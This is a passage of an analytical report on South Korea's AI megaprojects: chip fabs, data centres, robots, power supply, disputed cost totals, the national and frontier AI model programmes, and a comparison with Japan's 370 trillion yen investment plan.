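The government wants these data centres to give priority to Korean AI chips and software, according to its own summary, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026). A month later, SK Telecom and Naver agreed in San Francisco to equip large sites with Nvidia processors. Korean chips may still be used in the remaining capacity, particularly for running finished models, which is less demanding than training them.

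### The robots

The physical AI project has the most ambitious goals and the vaguest budget. Korea already uses more industrial robots per worker than almost any other country, but it depends on foreign suppliers for many key parts. The government wants the country to rank among the top three makers of AI robots and to lead the world in physical AI by 2030. *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑* (Lee, 2026), a briefing from Pusan National University, also lists a target of raising Korea's share of the humanoid robot market from 1% to 20%.

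Under the plan, factories in ten industries would collect data on how their workers and machines do each task, and developers would use it to train a Korean foundation model for robots. Companies would then build humanoid robots for those industries, sell them commercially from 2028, and put at least 1,000 AI robots a year into workplaces. Hyundai's investment would help start a "robot foundry", a plant that makes robots to other companies' designs, on reclaimed land at Saemangeum on the west coast. The region around Daegu would test industrial robots in car, shipbuilding and electronics plants.

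The state would help fund research, train 10,000 specialists and grant temporary exemptions from rules that keep new robots out of workplaces. A thousand robots a year is a small number for a country that already has hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. It suits a programme meant to gather data and prove that the machines work, but a 20% share of the humanoid market would require much higher production.

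### Why the totals differ

News reports put the programme's cost at anywhere from $650 billion to more than $3 trillion, mostly because their totals include different items.

| Total (won) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 trillion | Korean media estimates made before the announcement |
| 1,350 trillion ($880 billion) | Matches the four southwestern fabs plus the first phase of data centres |
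| 1,461 trillion | The same two items plus packaging and research |
| About 1,500 trillion ($971 billion or $974 billion) | Apparently the 1,461 trillion, rounded up |
| 1,558 trillion | The three megaprojects, according to the government's summary |
| 4,755 trillion | Long-term domestic investment by Samsung (2,655 trillion) and SK (2,100 trillion) |

The $880 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026). The $974 billion figure comes from *South Korea's trillion-dollar AI bet raises questions over politics, not technology* (Yoo, 2026).

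The government has cited different totals. Its English summary of the briefing gave 1,558 trillion won without a breakdown, which is 97 trillion more than the items Samil PwC listed. Those items included nothing for physical AI, so robots may account for part of the gap. In San Francisco, President Lee used the much larger company total, rounded to 4,700 trillion. By November the government cited 1,600 trillion won in planned private investment (Wang, 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*).

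About 1,500 trillion is the most defensible figure for the cost of the megaprojects themselves. The 4,755 trillion that Lee quoted abroad includes investments that Samsung and SK had already planned, and it overlaps with the government's list. More than half of it, 2,630 trillion, is for Yongin and Pyeongtaek, both in the greater Seoul area, which Lee's programme is supposed to relieve.

Exchange rates widen the spread in dollar figures. A dollar bought about 1,540 won in June but only about 1,330 by early November, so 1,461 trillion won was worth roughly $950 billion at the first rate and $1.1 trillion at the second.

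### Powering the plan

Korea's electricity demand peaked at about 97 gigawatts in August 2024, then a record. Data centres drawing 18.4 gigawatts would equal 19% of that peak. The four southwestern fabs need another 6.3 gigawatts and the Yongin cluster about 15, according to Kim Sung-whan, the climate and energy minister, in 이 (2026), in *[메가프로젝트] 기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급*. Together the data centres and fabs would need 39.7 gigawatts, or about 41% of the 2024 peak.

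Actual demand would be somewhat lower, because data centres rarely draw their full rated power. But the data centres and fabs would run day and night, while the national peak lasts only a few hours on a hot afternoon. If the data centres averaged 80% of their capacity, they would use about 129 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of the roughly 550 terawatt-hours Korea now consumes.

Kim Sung-whan promised to use every source of energy, including solar, wind, nuclear, gas and eventually hydrogen. The government aims for 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026). Solar panels in Korea produce about 15% of their rated output on average, so 100 gigawatts of solar would supply an average of about 15 gigawatts, and none at night without storage. Wind turbines produce a larger share of their rated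 output but take longer to build. The newest Korean reactors produce 1.4 gigawatts each, so the data centres alone would need the equivalent of 13. A reactor takes around a decade to plan and build. Gas is therefore the most likely source of much of the extra power in the early 2030s, although the government has not presented the plan that way.

The southwest's one real advantage is its surplus of nuclear, solar and wind power, which it sends to Seoul because it has little industry to use it. Fabs near the power stations would reduce the need for long transmission lines, which local residents often oppose. But 이 and 임 (2026), in *'서남권 반도체' 재생에너지로는 전력 한계… 인재확보도 관건 [3대 메가 프로젝트]*, warned that renewable energy could not meet the fabs' needs by itself. A fab needs steady power at all hours because even a brief interruption can ruin the wafers being processed.

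On 12 August the climate ministry, the state electricity company KEPCO, the regional government, Samsung and SK Hynix signed an agreement on supplying power to the southwestern site. KEPCO would deliver about 3 gigawatts from 2029 through a branch from an existing line, then add a second line and substation to bring the total above 6 gigawatts. The parties have not yet agreed on the second line's route. Public bodies and the companies will split the cost of the first stage according to use, and the treasury may cover part of the companies' share (한, 2026, *전남광주통합특별시, '호남권·용인 반도체 메가프로젝트 전력공급' 협약 체결*). The agreement is a useful step, but KEPCO's record of late grid projects makes the 2029 date doubtful.

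Water is another constraint, as the fabs need 650,000 tonnes a day, which the government would take from dams and other sources. Two days after the announcement, 김 (2026), in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?*, reported that the plans for power and water still set little more than a general direction. Planning those supplies at Yongin had taken at least two years.

### The dispute over the region and the timing

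The southwest, known as Honam, has long been the stronghold of Lee's Democratic Party, and the announcement came shortly before the party chose a new leader. Critics saw the plan as a political favour to the region. The conservative People Power Party called it interventionist and raised the possibility of a parliamentary inquiry. Its lawmakers argued that companies should decide where to build, and doubted that Honam had the workers and suppliers that advanced fabs need.

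The government replied that the companies had chosen the site. On 6 July Kang Hoon-sik, Lee's chief of staff, said they had judged Gwangju's military airport the most suitable of the candidates, according to Financial News' *800 Trillion Won Semiconductor Cluster to Be Built on Gwangju Military Airport* (2026). 김 (2026), in *[3대 메가프로젝트] 용인만으론 부족하다…삼성·SK, 서남권 반도체 벨트 띄운 이유*, gave commercial reasons for the choice, pointing to the large plots of land and the better prospects for power and water.

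Still, a company can choose the best site within Honam without having chosen the region, and SK Hynix's interest in overseas sites suggests Honam was not its obvious first choice. Lee himself weakened the government's reply on 29 November, when he told reporters, "We're past the point of leaving things to companies alone." The evidence fits a bargain in which the state picked the region and offered enough support to make it acceptable.

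Staff may be harder to secure than land. Park (2026), in *'Race against time'*, named workers' reluctance to leave the Seoul area and scattered supply chains as obstacles. In response, the government plans to let companies lead the building of new towns with housing, schools and hospitals, and to train 100,000 people for the chip industry. New towns take years to attract families, so the first fabs would probably depend on staff transferred from the Seoul area.

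Yoo also reported complaints that officials had made the plan behind closed doors and that key AI policymakers were missing from the announcement. The government has since held joint reviews with the companies and promised a law on "mega-zones" with tax incentives and regulatory exemptions, which the ruling party aimed to pass by the end of 2026. A parliamentary debate would address some of the complaints about secrecy, but it would come after the government had settled the location and the main sums.

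The government defends the timing by pointing to the memory shortage and foreign competition. Those are good reasons to build soon, but they don't explain why the announcement couldn't wait a few weeks.

### Dependence on memory profits

SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects the group to invest more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next decade. The group can afford that at present, as SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 84 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But in 2023, when memory prices collapsed, SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won on revenue of about 33 trillion. In another such year, its revenue would equal about a third of the group's planned annual investment, and it would have no profit to contribute.

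Samsung, which also makes phones and displays, has a larger plan. It told regulators it would invest 2,450 trillion won in Korea between 2026 and 2040, an average of more than 160 trillion a year. According to Yoo, investors wary of the memory industry's booms and busts had little faith in ten-year projections.

The state's contribution depends on the same market. According to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), the finance ministry plans to put the extra tax revenue from the chip boom into a fund for long-term investment in young people, skills, the regions and advanced industry. If memory prices fell, the companies would need more public help just as this revenue shrank. The industry minister has promised to use budgets, funds and policy finance (loans and investment from state institutions), but has not said how much of the programme they would cover.

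SK Hynix's long-term contracts give it some security, and both companies can delay buying equipment, which usually costs more than the building that houses it. These protections would save the companies from ruin, but partly by shrinking or postponing the programme.

The plunge in Korean shares in June and July made it more expensive to raise money by selling new stock, but memory makers have little need to do that as long as their record profits hold. The data centres are more exposed to falling share prices. SK Telecom's annual revenue is below 20 trillion won, a small fraction of what SK's 15 gigawatts would cost, so the money would have to come from SK Hynix, lenders, tenants or foreign partners. A long fall in technology shares would make most of these funders more cautious.

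### Progress by December 2026

Work is furthest along in Chungcheong. On 12 November President Lee and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, attended a ceremony at the company's Onyang campus to break ground on three Samsung projects. In the southwest, the fabs were still in preparation and moving the air base remained the biggest uncertainty, according to 안 (2026), in *[지방시대 新성장엔진]〈3〉중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'…메가프로젝트 이행 속도 갈린다*.

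In August Lee ordered the defence ministry to move the base's functions temporarily to another airfield by mid-2028, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2026). According to Chiang's *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* (2026), the industry's target in July was to have four fabs running within four years. If the air force left in mid-2028, the companies would have about two years to build and equip the fabs, or three under the government's five-year target. A single fab often takes that long on a site that is ready. One fab by 2031 looks possible, but four would require the companies to start building on part of the base before the air force had left.

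By the end of November, Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing to sign agreements with the land ministry and the state land corporation. Samsung would reportedly take the southern half of the site and SK Hynix the northern half. The agreements are non-binding and will probably contain no construction schedule or production targets, according to *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026). Nam added that the companies would find it hard to withdraw once they had signed with the state.

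The project has also led to a trade dispute. In late November the US Trade Representative cited the southwestern complex as an example of Korean policy adding to a global glut of chips, and said Korea was expanding capacity "untethered to market conditions". Korean industry officials replied that American technology companies were asking them for more memory, and suspected that Washington was preparing new tariffs or pressing for more factories in the United States. The charge seems inconsistent with today's market, because memory is scarce and SK Hynix's output is almost sold out for years. It would become more plausible if demand fell in the early 2030s, just as the new fabs opened.

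## Korea's effort to build its own AI models

Very little of Korea's money goes to its own AI models, although Handelsblatt thought the country's emphasis on them set it apart from Japan. The most expensive model project the government has planned would cost about 16 trillion won, including private investment, or roughly 1% of the cost of the three megaprojects. But training a model is much cheaper than building a chip plant, and the government has two programmes for it. The national foundation model project, a competition between companies, began in 2025. The frontier project, due to start in 2027, would concentrate far more computing power on one larger effort.

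### The competition

The government announced the national project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign AI company. It planned to judge several candidates every six months, drop the weakest and give their resources to the rest. Fifteen groups of companies applied and five won places in August 2025, according to Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. A sixth team joined later.

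| Team | Background | Model in January 2026 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Research arm of the LG group | K-EXAONE, 236 billion parameters | Still competing |
| SK Telecom | Phone operator in the SK group | A.X K1, 519 billion | Still competing |
| Upstage | AI start-up | Solar Open, about 100 billion | Still competing |
| Naver Cloud | Cloud company of the internet firm Naver | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, 32 billion | Out after the first round |
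| NC AI | AI company of the games maker NCSoft | VAETKI, about 100 billion | Out after the first round |
| Motif Technologies | Start-up with fewer than 30 staff | Had not yet joined | Out after the second round |

Parameters are the numbers a developer adjusts during training. A model with more parameters can usually learn more, but is more expensive to train and run.

In the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and shared it among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly paying Korean companies for books, news articles and television broadcasts that every team could use. Each team also received about $2 million to buy its own data and could claim about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, though only Upstage did. Kan and colleagues put the project's total budget at about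 $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of American AI companies.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, counted for 40% of each team's score, expert review for 35% and user trials for 25%. The government planned to cut the number of teams to four, then three, then two, and to give each winner 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

### Naver's disqualification

NC AI came last in the first round, and under the original plan it would have been the only team to leave. But the government also disqualified Naver for using parts of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

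Naver's system could handle images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, smaller neural networks that turn an image or a recording into numbers the main language model can process, which Naver had taken from Qwen. The government had not made clear beforehand which foreign components the teams could use. After the teams submitted their models, it decided that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every part from scratch themselves. Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could switch to them at any time, but the government refused to readmit it.

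The rule works better as a test of skill than as a safeguard for independence. Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, so the borrowed parts gave Alibaba no control over Naver's system. Still, a team that relies on Alibaba's encoders may be unable to upgrade if Alibaba stops publishing new ones. Settling the rule after the deadline was unfair to Naver, whatever the rule's merits.

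The government then held an extra contest to fill the empty place. The winner was Motif, which had split off from the Korean AI software company Moreh in February 2025.

### How good the models are

LG came first in the opening round. In January 2026 its K-EXAONE model scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, which the research firm Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. The best Chinese open-weight models scored about 42, and the best American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about 50. Kan and colleagues consider a ten-point gap a clear step up in ability, similar to the difference between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

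The four remaining teams released new models in July. The two start-ups, Motif and Upstage, clearly beat LG and SK Telecom on benchmarks with models less than half the size. Motif 3 did best, scoring ten points more than Upstage's model on the index. It also beat the two best American open-weight models at the time, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but remained behind the best Chinese ones.

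Motif had raised only $17 million, compared with the $2 billion Thinking Machines raised in its first funding round, and had 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Kan and colleagues estimated that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. They concluded that almost any large country could afford to train a good open-weight model. That seems right for a model at Motif's level, but Motif's spending is a poor guide to the cost of matching the best closed models, which were still well ahead.

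The project requires teams to publish their models, but the licences differ. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, while LG wrote its own terms for K-EXAONE. Chinese developers also set conditions. Moonshot AI, for example, requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3.

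### The elimination of Motif

On 18 August the government announced that Motif had been eliminated. Motif had the best benchmark results of the four teams but came last in both the expert review and the user trials, which together made up 60% of the score.

Kan and colleagues called the result "baffling". They said the government had not explained what tasks the users tried or how they judged the answers. The users also knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies. Ten outside experts graded the teams on criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", where a large group like LG or SK has an obvious advantage. Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology overseas. They found that fear odd, since the project requires teams to publish their technology anyway.

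The experts' fear was more reasonable than Kan and colleagues allowed. Even after a model is published, a foreign buyer could hire the whole team that made it. The government was also choosing who should build the next, larger model, so it had reason to ask whether a company with fewer than 30 employees could do it. But it could have reduced that risk by giving Motif more money and computing power. Kan and colleagues warned that Motif might now have to leave Korea to find both, which would cause the loss the experts feared.

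The objection to the user trials is harder to answer, because those trials decided a quarter of the score and hiding the models' names would have taken almost no effort. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge of the project, later acknowledged that the competition had stigmatised the losers and caused public controversy. He said this was unavoidable because resources were limited (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

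Motif still has state-backed work through a group led by the phone company KT, which won a place in "AI for All", a government programme to offer the public free AI services. Naver also sought other state work. In August it joined LG's companies in bidding for a contract to build a cybersecurity model, against a group led by SK Telecom and Upstage. 최 (2026) reported in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* that both alliances formed on the day of the deadline. Companies that were rivals in the national project chose to pool their models when the rules allowed it.

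LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round. In October officials were still discussing the criteria with them. The government meant to choose the two winners by the end of 2026, but the evaluation is now due to finish around February 2027.

### The frontier project

By the time Motif left, the science ministry doubted that the competition could produce a good enough model. Ryu said the government and the companies agreed that the global race had changed in April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The ministry asked companies and experts whether giving each finalist more GPUs would close the gap, and they replied that Korea would have to concentrate its resources (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

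The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, roughly ten times the budget of the national project. The September budget proposal set out how it would spend the money:

| Item | Won | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation |
| Training data | 0.8 trillion | About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data |
| Researchers | 0.025 trillion | A programme for specialists in generative AI |

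These figures come from *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The first two items account for the 3.9 trillion and 0.8 trillion usually quoted, and the third is too small to affect the rounded figures.

The processors look expensive at 385 million won (about $285,000) each. That is nearly three times the cost per GPU at Naver's enlarged data centre, where $10 billion is meant to cover most of a site with about 100,000 GPUs. The state's price may include servers, networking and several years of operation, or the ministry may be counting larger units than Naver does. The data is also expensive, at a budgeted 0.8 won per token (a word or part of a word), or about $590 per million tokens. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the purchase can only supplement material that developers already have. The price makes sense if the state is buying specialised text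 that is not on the open web.

The state would take shares in the project instead of giving a grant, so that taxpayers could benefit if it succeeded. Companies would have to add private money. Officials described this as matching, but according to figures cited in parliament in October, the state would contribute about 5 trillion won and the private sector 11 trillion. The ministry is considering a new company to hold the investment, but has not decided whether to create one or whether to admit foreign investors. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will examine the finances because the state is buying equity.

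The ministry first considered giving the project to the two winners of the national competition. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that raising each winner's allocation from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would have led to accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold an open call and buy shares (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The winners will be able to join the frontier project or concentrate on models for particular industries, and the ministry is considering giving them some preference in the selection.

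An open call has not satisfied the opposition. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could give a favoured group a monopoly, and he feared that the government would press companies to contribute. At an earlier hearing, he had demanded records of who had approved the project. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, but that some meetings had no finished minutes, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

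유 (2026) pointed out in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* in mid-October that companies still did not know how the government would choose participants or what they would gain by joining. Private investors are meant to provide more than twice as much as the state, so this uncertainty could delay the project even with public money in place.

### What parliament approved

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and appears to have funded the frontier project almost in full. The approved science budget includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and researchers and provides for work to begin on a world-class Korean model, according to 연 (2026), in *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*. That breakdown does not list the frontier project separately, but the amount and purposes match the September proposal, whose three items total 4.675 trillion won. Korean reports give that total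 as either 4.6 trillion or 4.7 trillion.

The main doubt about funding comes from the new Future Response Fund, through which the government planned to pay for the project (이데일리, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, 2026). Parliament cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026). But the science ministry's total budget rose slightly during the parliamentary review, so a large cut to its most expensive AI project is unlikely.

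The government intended to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose recipients around February, after the national competition's third evaluation, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Even on that schedule, the chosen companies would still have to raise private money and install the processors before they could train a model on them.

### The American access order

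On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic immediately cut off every user, including Americans. 이 (2026), in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급*, called this a global "AI shutdown" that had made governments see AI as something a state could control and use as a weapon. The order made no exception for Korea, despite its strength in memory chips.

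The shutdown lasted less than twelve weeks, since Kan and colleagues wrote about it as a past event on 1 September. They reported that the US government had delayed two OpenAI models, and they expected access to the strongest models to become more restricted. They thought it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic would one day stop selling outside developers access to their best models.

The order strengthened the case for a Korean model by showing that the United States would cut off its allies along with everyone else, but it probably did not prompt the frontier project. Park told parliament that the science ministry had sent a draft budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, two weeks before the order. Ryu also traced the change in thinking to Mythos in April.

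### The case against relying on open-weight models

A Korean company can already protect itself from such an order by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. The best open-weight models are Chinese and better than anything Korea has made, so the government needs another reason to spend trillions of won on a domestic one.

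Bae argued that Korea had to build up its own ability even while foreign models were freely available, because the supply of new ones could stop. He told reporters in July that China "could also switch to a closed model at any time" once its models were good enough, according to ICE's *Korea Outlines 3.5 Trillion Won Plan to Develop Frontier AI* (2026), a bulletin from the Italian trade agency.

Kan and colleagues made a similar point by imagining an organisation in 2028 that had to keep its data on its own computers and was stuck with the AI of 2027 because it could find no new open-weight model to run there. The risk is greatest in cybersecurity, because a defender with last year's model may face attackers who have this year's. Bae's first step fits this concern. He promised to have a model by the end of 2026 that would look for weaknesses in public-sector computer systems.

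The argument is weaker for most other uses, because a year-old model can still translate a contract or summarise a medical file. A ministry worried about losing access could keep copies of several foreign models and replace them with newer ones for as long as those remain available. That would cost far less than the frontier project, but it would not teach Korean engineers how to train a leading model, which they could not learn quickly in an emergency.

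Describing the government's target, Ryu said Korea could aim to come close to the top Chinese models but called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. If the project succeeds and China keeps publishing its models, Korea will have spent about 16 trillion won on models close in quality to ones it could have downloaded. The project is best understood as insurance against losing access to foreign models. Whether it is worth the price depends mainly on how likely China is to stop publishing its models, which Bae did not try to estimate.

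### Is the money enough?

Ryu's answer also supports much of the objection that Korea is spending too little, because 10,000 processors are a small part of what the country plans to install. The data centres discussed in San Francisco would hold about 2 million GPUs, and Naver's site alone would hold 100,000. Most of that capacity will serve commercial customers, and Kan and colleagues expect companies to sell much of it to Anthropic or OpenAI.

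They also argued that having so many domestic data centres would let Korea expand its own model work quickly if needed. The government could rent GPUs there or, in an emergency, perhaps require the owners to give Korean developers priority. But foreign tenants would presumably have contracts, and breaking them would damage Korea's reputation for reliability. The capacity is more useful if the government reserves some of it before a crisis.

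Motif's results cast doubt on the need for a much bigger budget. If about $15 million of computing can produce the best open-weight model outside China, a few billion dollars ought to achieve a great deal. But each further improvement usually costs more than the last, and Chinese developers will keep improving their models while Korea installs its machines. Motif's results show that talent can make up for some of the missing money, which makes the company's elimination look worse.

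### American processors and the supply chain

A Korean model trained on Nvidia processors would still depend on the United States, but a cutoff would take longer to affect it than a model that runs on American servers. Washington could cut off Anthropic's models within hours. If it banned processor exports, the processors already in Korea would keep running, and they would take several years to become badly outdated. Domestic models would therefore protect Korea well against a sudden shutdown but poorly against a long embargo.

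Korean processors could reduce that dependence, but the two main start-ups that make them, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind Nvidia and AMD. Kan and colleagues pointed to the start-ups' smaller scale, less mature software and limited availability. Both companies belong to groups that will run the AI for All services, Rebellions with KT and FuriosaAI with the internet company Kakao. Running finished models for those services is a sensible way for them to start.

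The columnist An Gwang-seop thinks the government is wrong to put AI models before the supply chain. He argued that other governments are trying to secure the kinds of inputs Korea still imports, such as processors, lithography machines and materials. The United States bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the European Union plans four or five computing centres with 100,000 advanced chips each. He also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that China now makes 41% of its own AI chips, up from about 20% in 2023.

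An is right about the dependence, but his examples also show how expensive it is to escape. The Intel stake cost the American government about $8.9 billion, more than twice what Korea plans to invest in the frontier project, and Intel still lags behind TSMC in making advanced chips. China has spent many years and far larger sums on its chip industry. Korea cannot hope to replace Nvidia, let alone the Dutch machines, with 4.7 trillion won, but it may be able to build a useful model. Models are among the cheapest parts of the supply chain to build domestically, which is a good reason to start with them, provided the government does not mistake them for full independence.

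An contrasted Korea with Japan, where he thought model development was a minor part of a much broader plan. That contrast also needs some qualification, because *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that the Japanese start-up Sakana AI is now developing its own foundation model, Sawara.

### Finding users

Domestic models offer little protection if companies and ministries still depend on foreign ones. The AI for All programme is the government's main attempt to create demand for Korean models. At least half of the models in each service must be Korean and meet the national project's standard for independent development, and at least 30% must be Korean models from companies other than the operator. Foreign models can make up no more than 20% (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*).

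In late August the government chose groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the services, with a full launch due by December. It budgeted 250 billion won for 2027, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and, by the science ministry's estimate, serve 10 million people a day. The services will give Korean developers users and practical experience, but a quota for Korean models in a free service can't stop people from using ChatGPT instead.

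Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told Kim that the state should build fewer public chatbots itself and become the first customer for commercial Korean AI services. Start-ups could then show other buyers a record of sales. Ministries would also test the models more severely than users of a free chatbot do, because they would have a reason to complain when a service they pay for fails.

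## Japan's 370 trillion yen plan, and how far it differs from Korea's approach

Japan's government expects companies and the state to invest more than 370 trillion yen in 17 fields by fiscal 2040. Only 101.6 trillion yen of that, or 27%, is for AI and semiconductors, and the rest is for fields such as medicines, satellites, video games and fish farming. Prime Minister Takaichi presented the total on 24 June, and her cabinet approved the strategy on 21 July, three days before the San Francisco summit.

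Handelsblatt was therefore right to call the plan broad. The contrast it draws with Korea is weaker for AI models, because Japan is also paying for a national model and may spend more public money on this than Korea does.

### The 17 fields

The government divided the fields into 62 products and technologies. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) published the expected investment for nearly all of them in a reference table, *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*. The field totals below are sums of these amounts.

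| Field | Trillion yen | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| AI and semiconductors | 101.6 | Chips, 68.0 |
| Medicines and advanced medical care | 64.1 | New drugs, 23.4 |
| Digital services and cybersecurity | 55.4 | Cloud, data centres and batteries, 32.7 |
| Entertainment content | 33.7 | Games, 24.5 |
| Synthetic biology | 33.6 | Biological drugs, 20.8 |
| Telecommunications | 28.8 | Next-generation wireless, 20.5 |
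| Energy and resources | 28.8 | Hydrogen, 6.2 |
| Aerospace | 18.5 | Satellites, 6.4 |
| Minerals and materials | 16.9 | Refining and recycling, 6.3 |
| Quantum technology | 13.2 | Quantum computing, 10.3 |
| Food technology | 9.7 | Plant factories, 4.6 |
| Defence, without warships | 4.7 | Technology with civilian and military uses, 4.3 |
| Ocean technology | 3.3 | Marine drones and sea monitoring, 1.2 each |
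| Fusion energy | 3.1 | Fusion energy, 3.1 |
| Disaster prevention | 2.6 | Disaster prevention, 2.6 |
| Port logistics | 1.2 | Warehouses, 0.6 |
| Shipbuilding | 1.1 | Next-generation ships, 1.0 |

The rows add up to about 420 trillion yen, 50 trillion more than the official total. Biological drugs and low-carbon iron each appear under two fields, and counting each only once reduces the sum to 395 trillion. The government also removed other overlaps but did not list them. The most likely one is between biological drugs and new drugs, since many new drugs are biological.

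Some forecasts also end early, in 2033 for games and 2035 for data centres, which is partly why officials write "more than" 370 trillion yen.

### How officials estimated the total

The 370 trillion yen is a forecast of investment, and the government has not budgeted for it. Working groups totalling 186 experts and business people met 54 times to draft a roadmap for each product, according to the prime minister's office. Ministries then asked leading companies how much they expected to invest if the government carried out the roadmaps, and added up the answers. Where a market had too many companies to ask, or the date was too distant, they extrapolated from growth rates.

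To estimate the state's share, officials assumed a fixed degree of public involvement at each stage of a technology's development, from research to mass production. They must therefore have a figure for public spending, but they published only the combined sums.

This method counts investment that companies would have made anyway. It also gave companies a reason to give high figures, since large plans strengthen the case for subsidies.

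Spread over 15 years, the total comes to about 25 trillion yen a year. Japanese companies' capital spending has stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen a year for three decades, according to a July presentation by the Cabinet Office's AI policy office. The government wants all private domestic investment to reach 250 trillion yen a year by 2040. In June its target was still 200 trillion, as shown in the first version of the table, the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*. The 17 fields would supply about a tenth of the new target in an average year, so most of the increase would have to come from elsewhere.

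### What goes to AI and chips

The 101.6 trillion yen consists of 68 trillion for chips, 23.1 trillion for "vertical AI" and 10.5 trillion for physical AI. Vertical AI means a system with its own data, model and application, built for one field, such as reading medical scans or planning a factory's production. The government counts data centres under digital services, an item that also includes batteries. Adding that item raises the AI-related share of the plan to 36%. Without chips and data centres, the share is 9%.

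Press coverage often made the AI part look larger or simpler than it is. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) called the whole 101.6 trillion yen a chip push, although a third of it is for robots and software. *Japan's 100 trillion won bet on physical AI challenges Korea's bid* (Jung, 2026) described physical AI as the plan's centrepiece, although it is only the tenth-largest of the 62 items and the government expects more than twice as much investment in games. Financial News even reported the 370 trillion yen as the economic benefit of a separate strategy for AI and robots.

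Japan once held about half of the world chip market and now has less than 10%. In the full roadmaps from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), officials blamed the decline on trade friction with the United States, slow digitalisation at home and Japan's insistence on doing everything alone. They want sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040.

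Japan's method, "System to Silicon", starts from the finished machine. A designer works out what a robot or car must sense, calculate and control, and then develops the chips for each task together. This suits Japan, which is still strong in sensors and in the older kinds of chips that control motors. The government also supports the most advanced chips, including the 2-nanometre chips that the state-backed company Rapidus hopes to mass-produce in Hokkaido.

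Korea's plans for chip factories are larger. Japan expects a total of 68 trillion yen of investment in chips by 2040. At July's exchange rates, that is between 600 and 625 trillion won, less than the cost of the four plants planned in southwestern Korea.

Costs are part of the reason. Kioxia, Japan's main memory maker, plans to invest about 5 trillion yen in its two factory sites by 2032, including its partner's share. It told the government in November that building a chip plant takes about 1.5 times as long in Japan as in Korea, and that electricity costs 40% less in Korea, according to 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示 首相、日銀ETFの追加売却益を新特別会計の財源に* (2026). Kioxia was asking for subsidies and tax relief at the time, so it had a strong incentive to stress the gap.

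### Money and legislation since June

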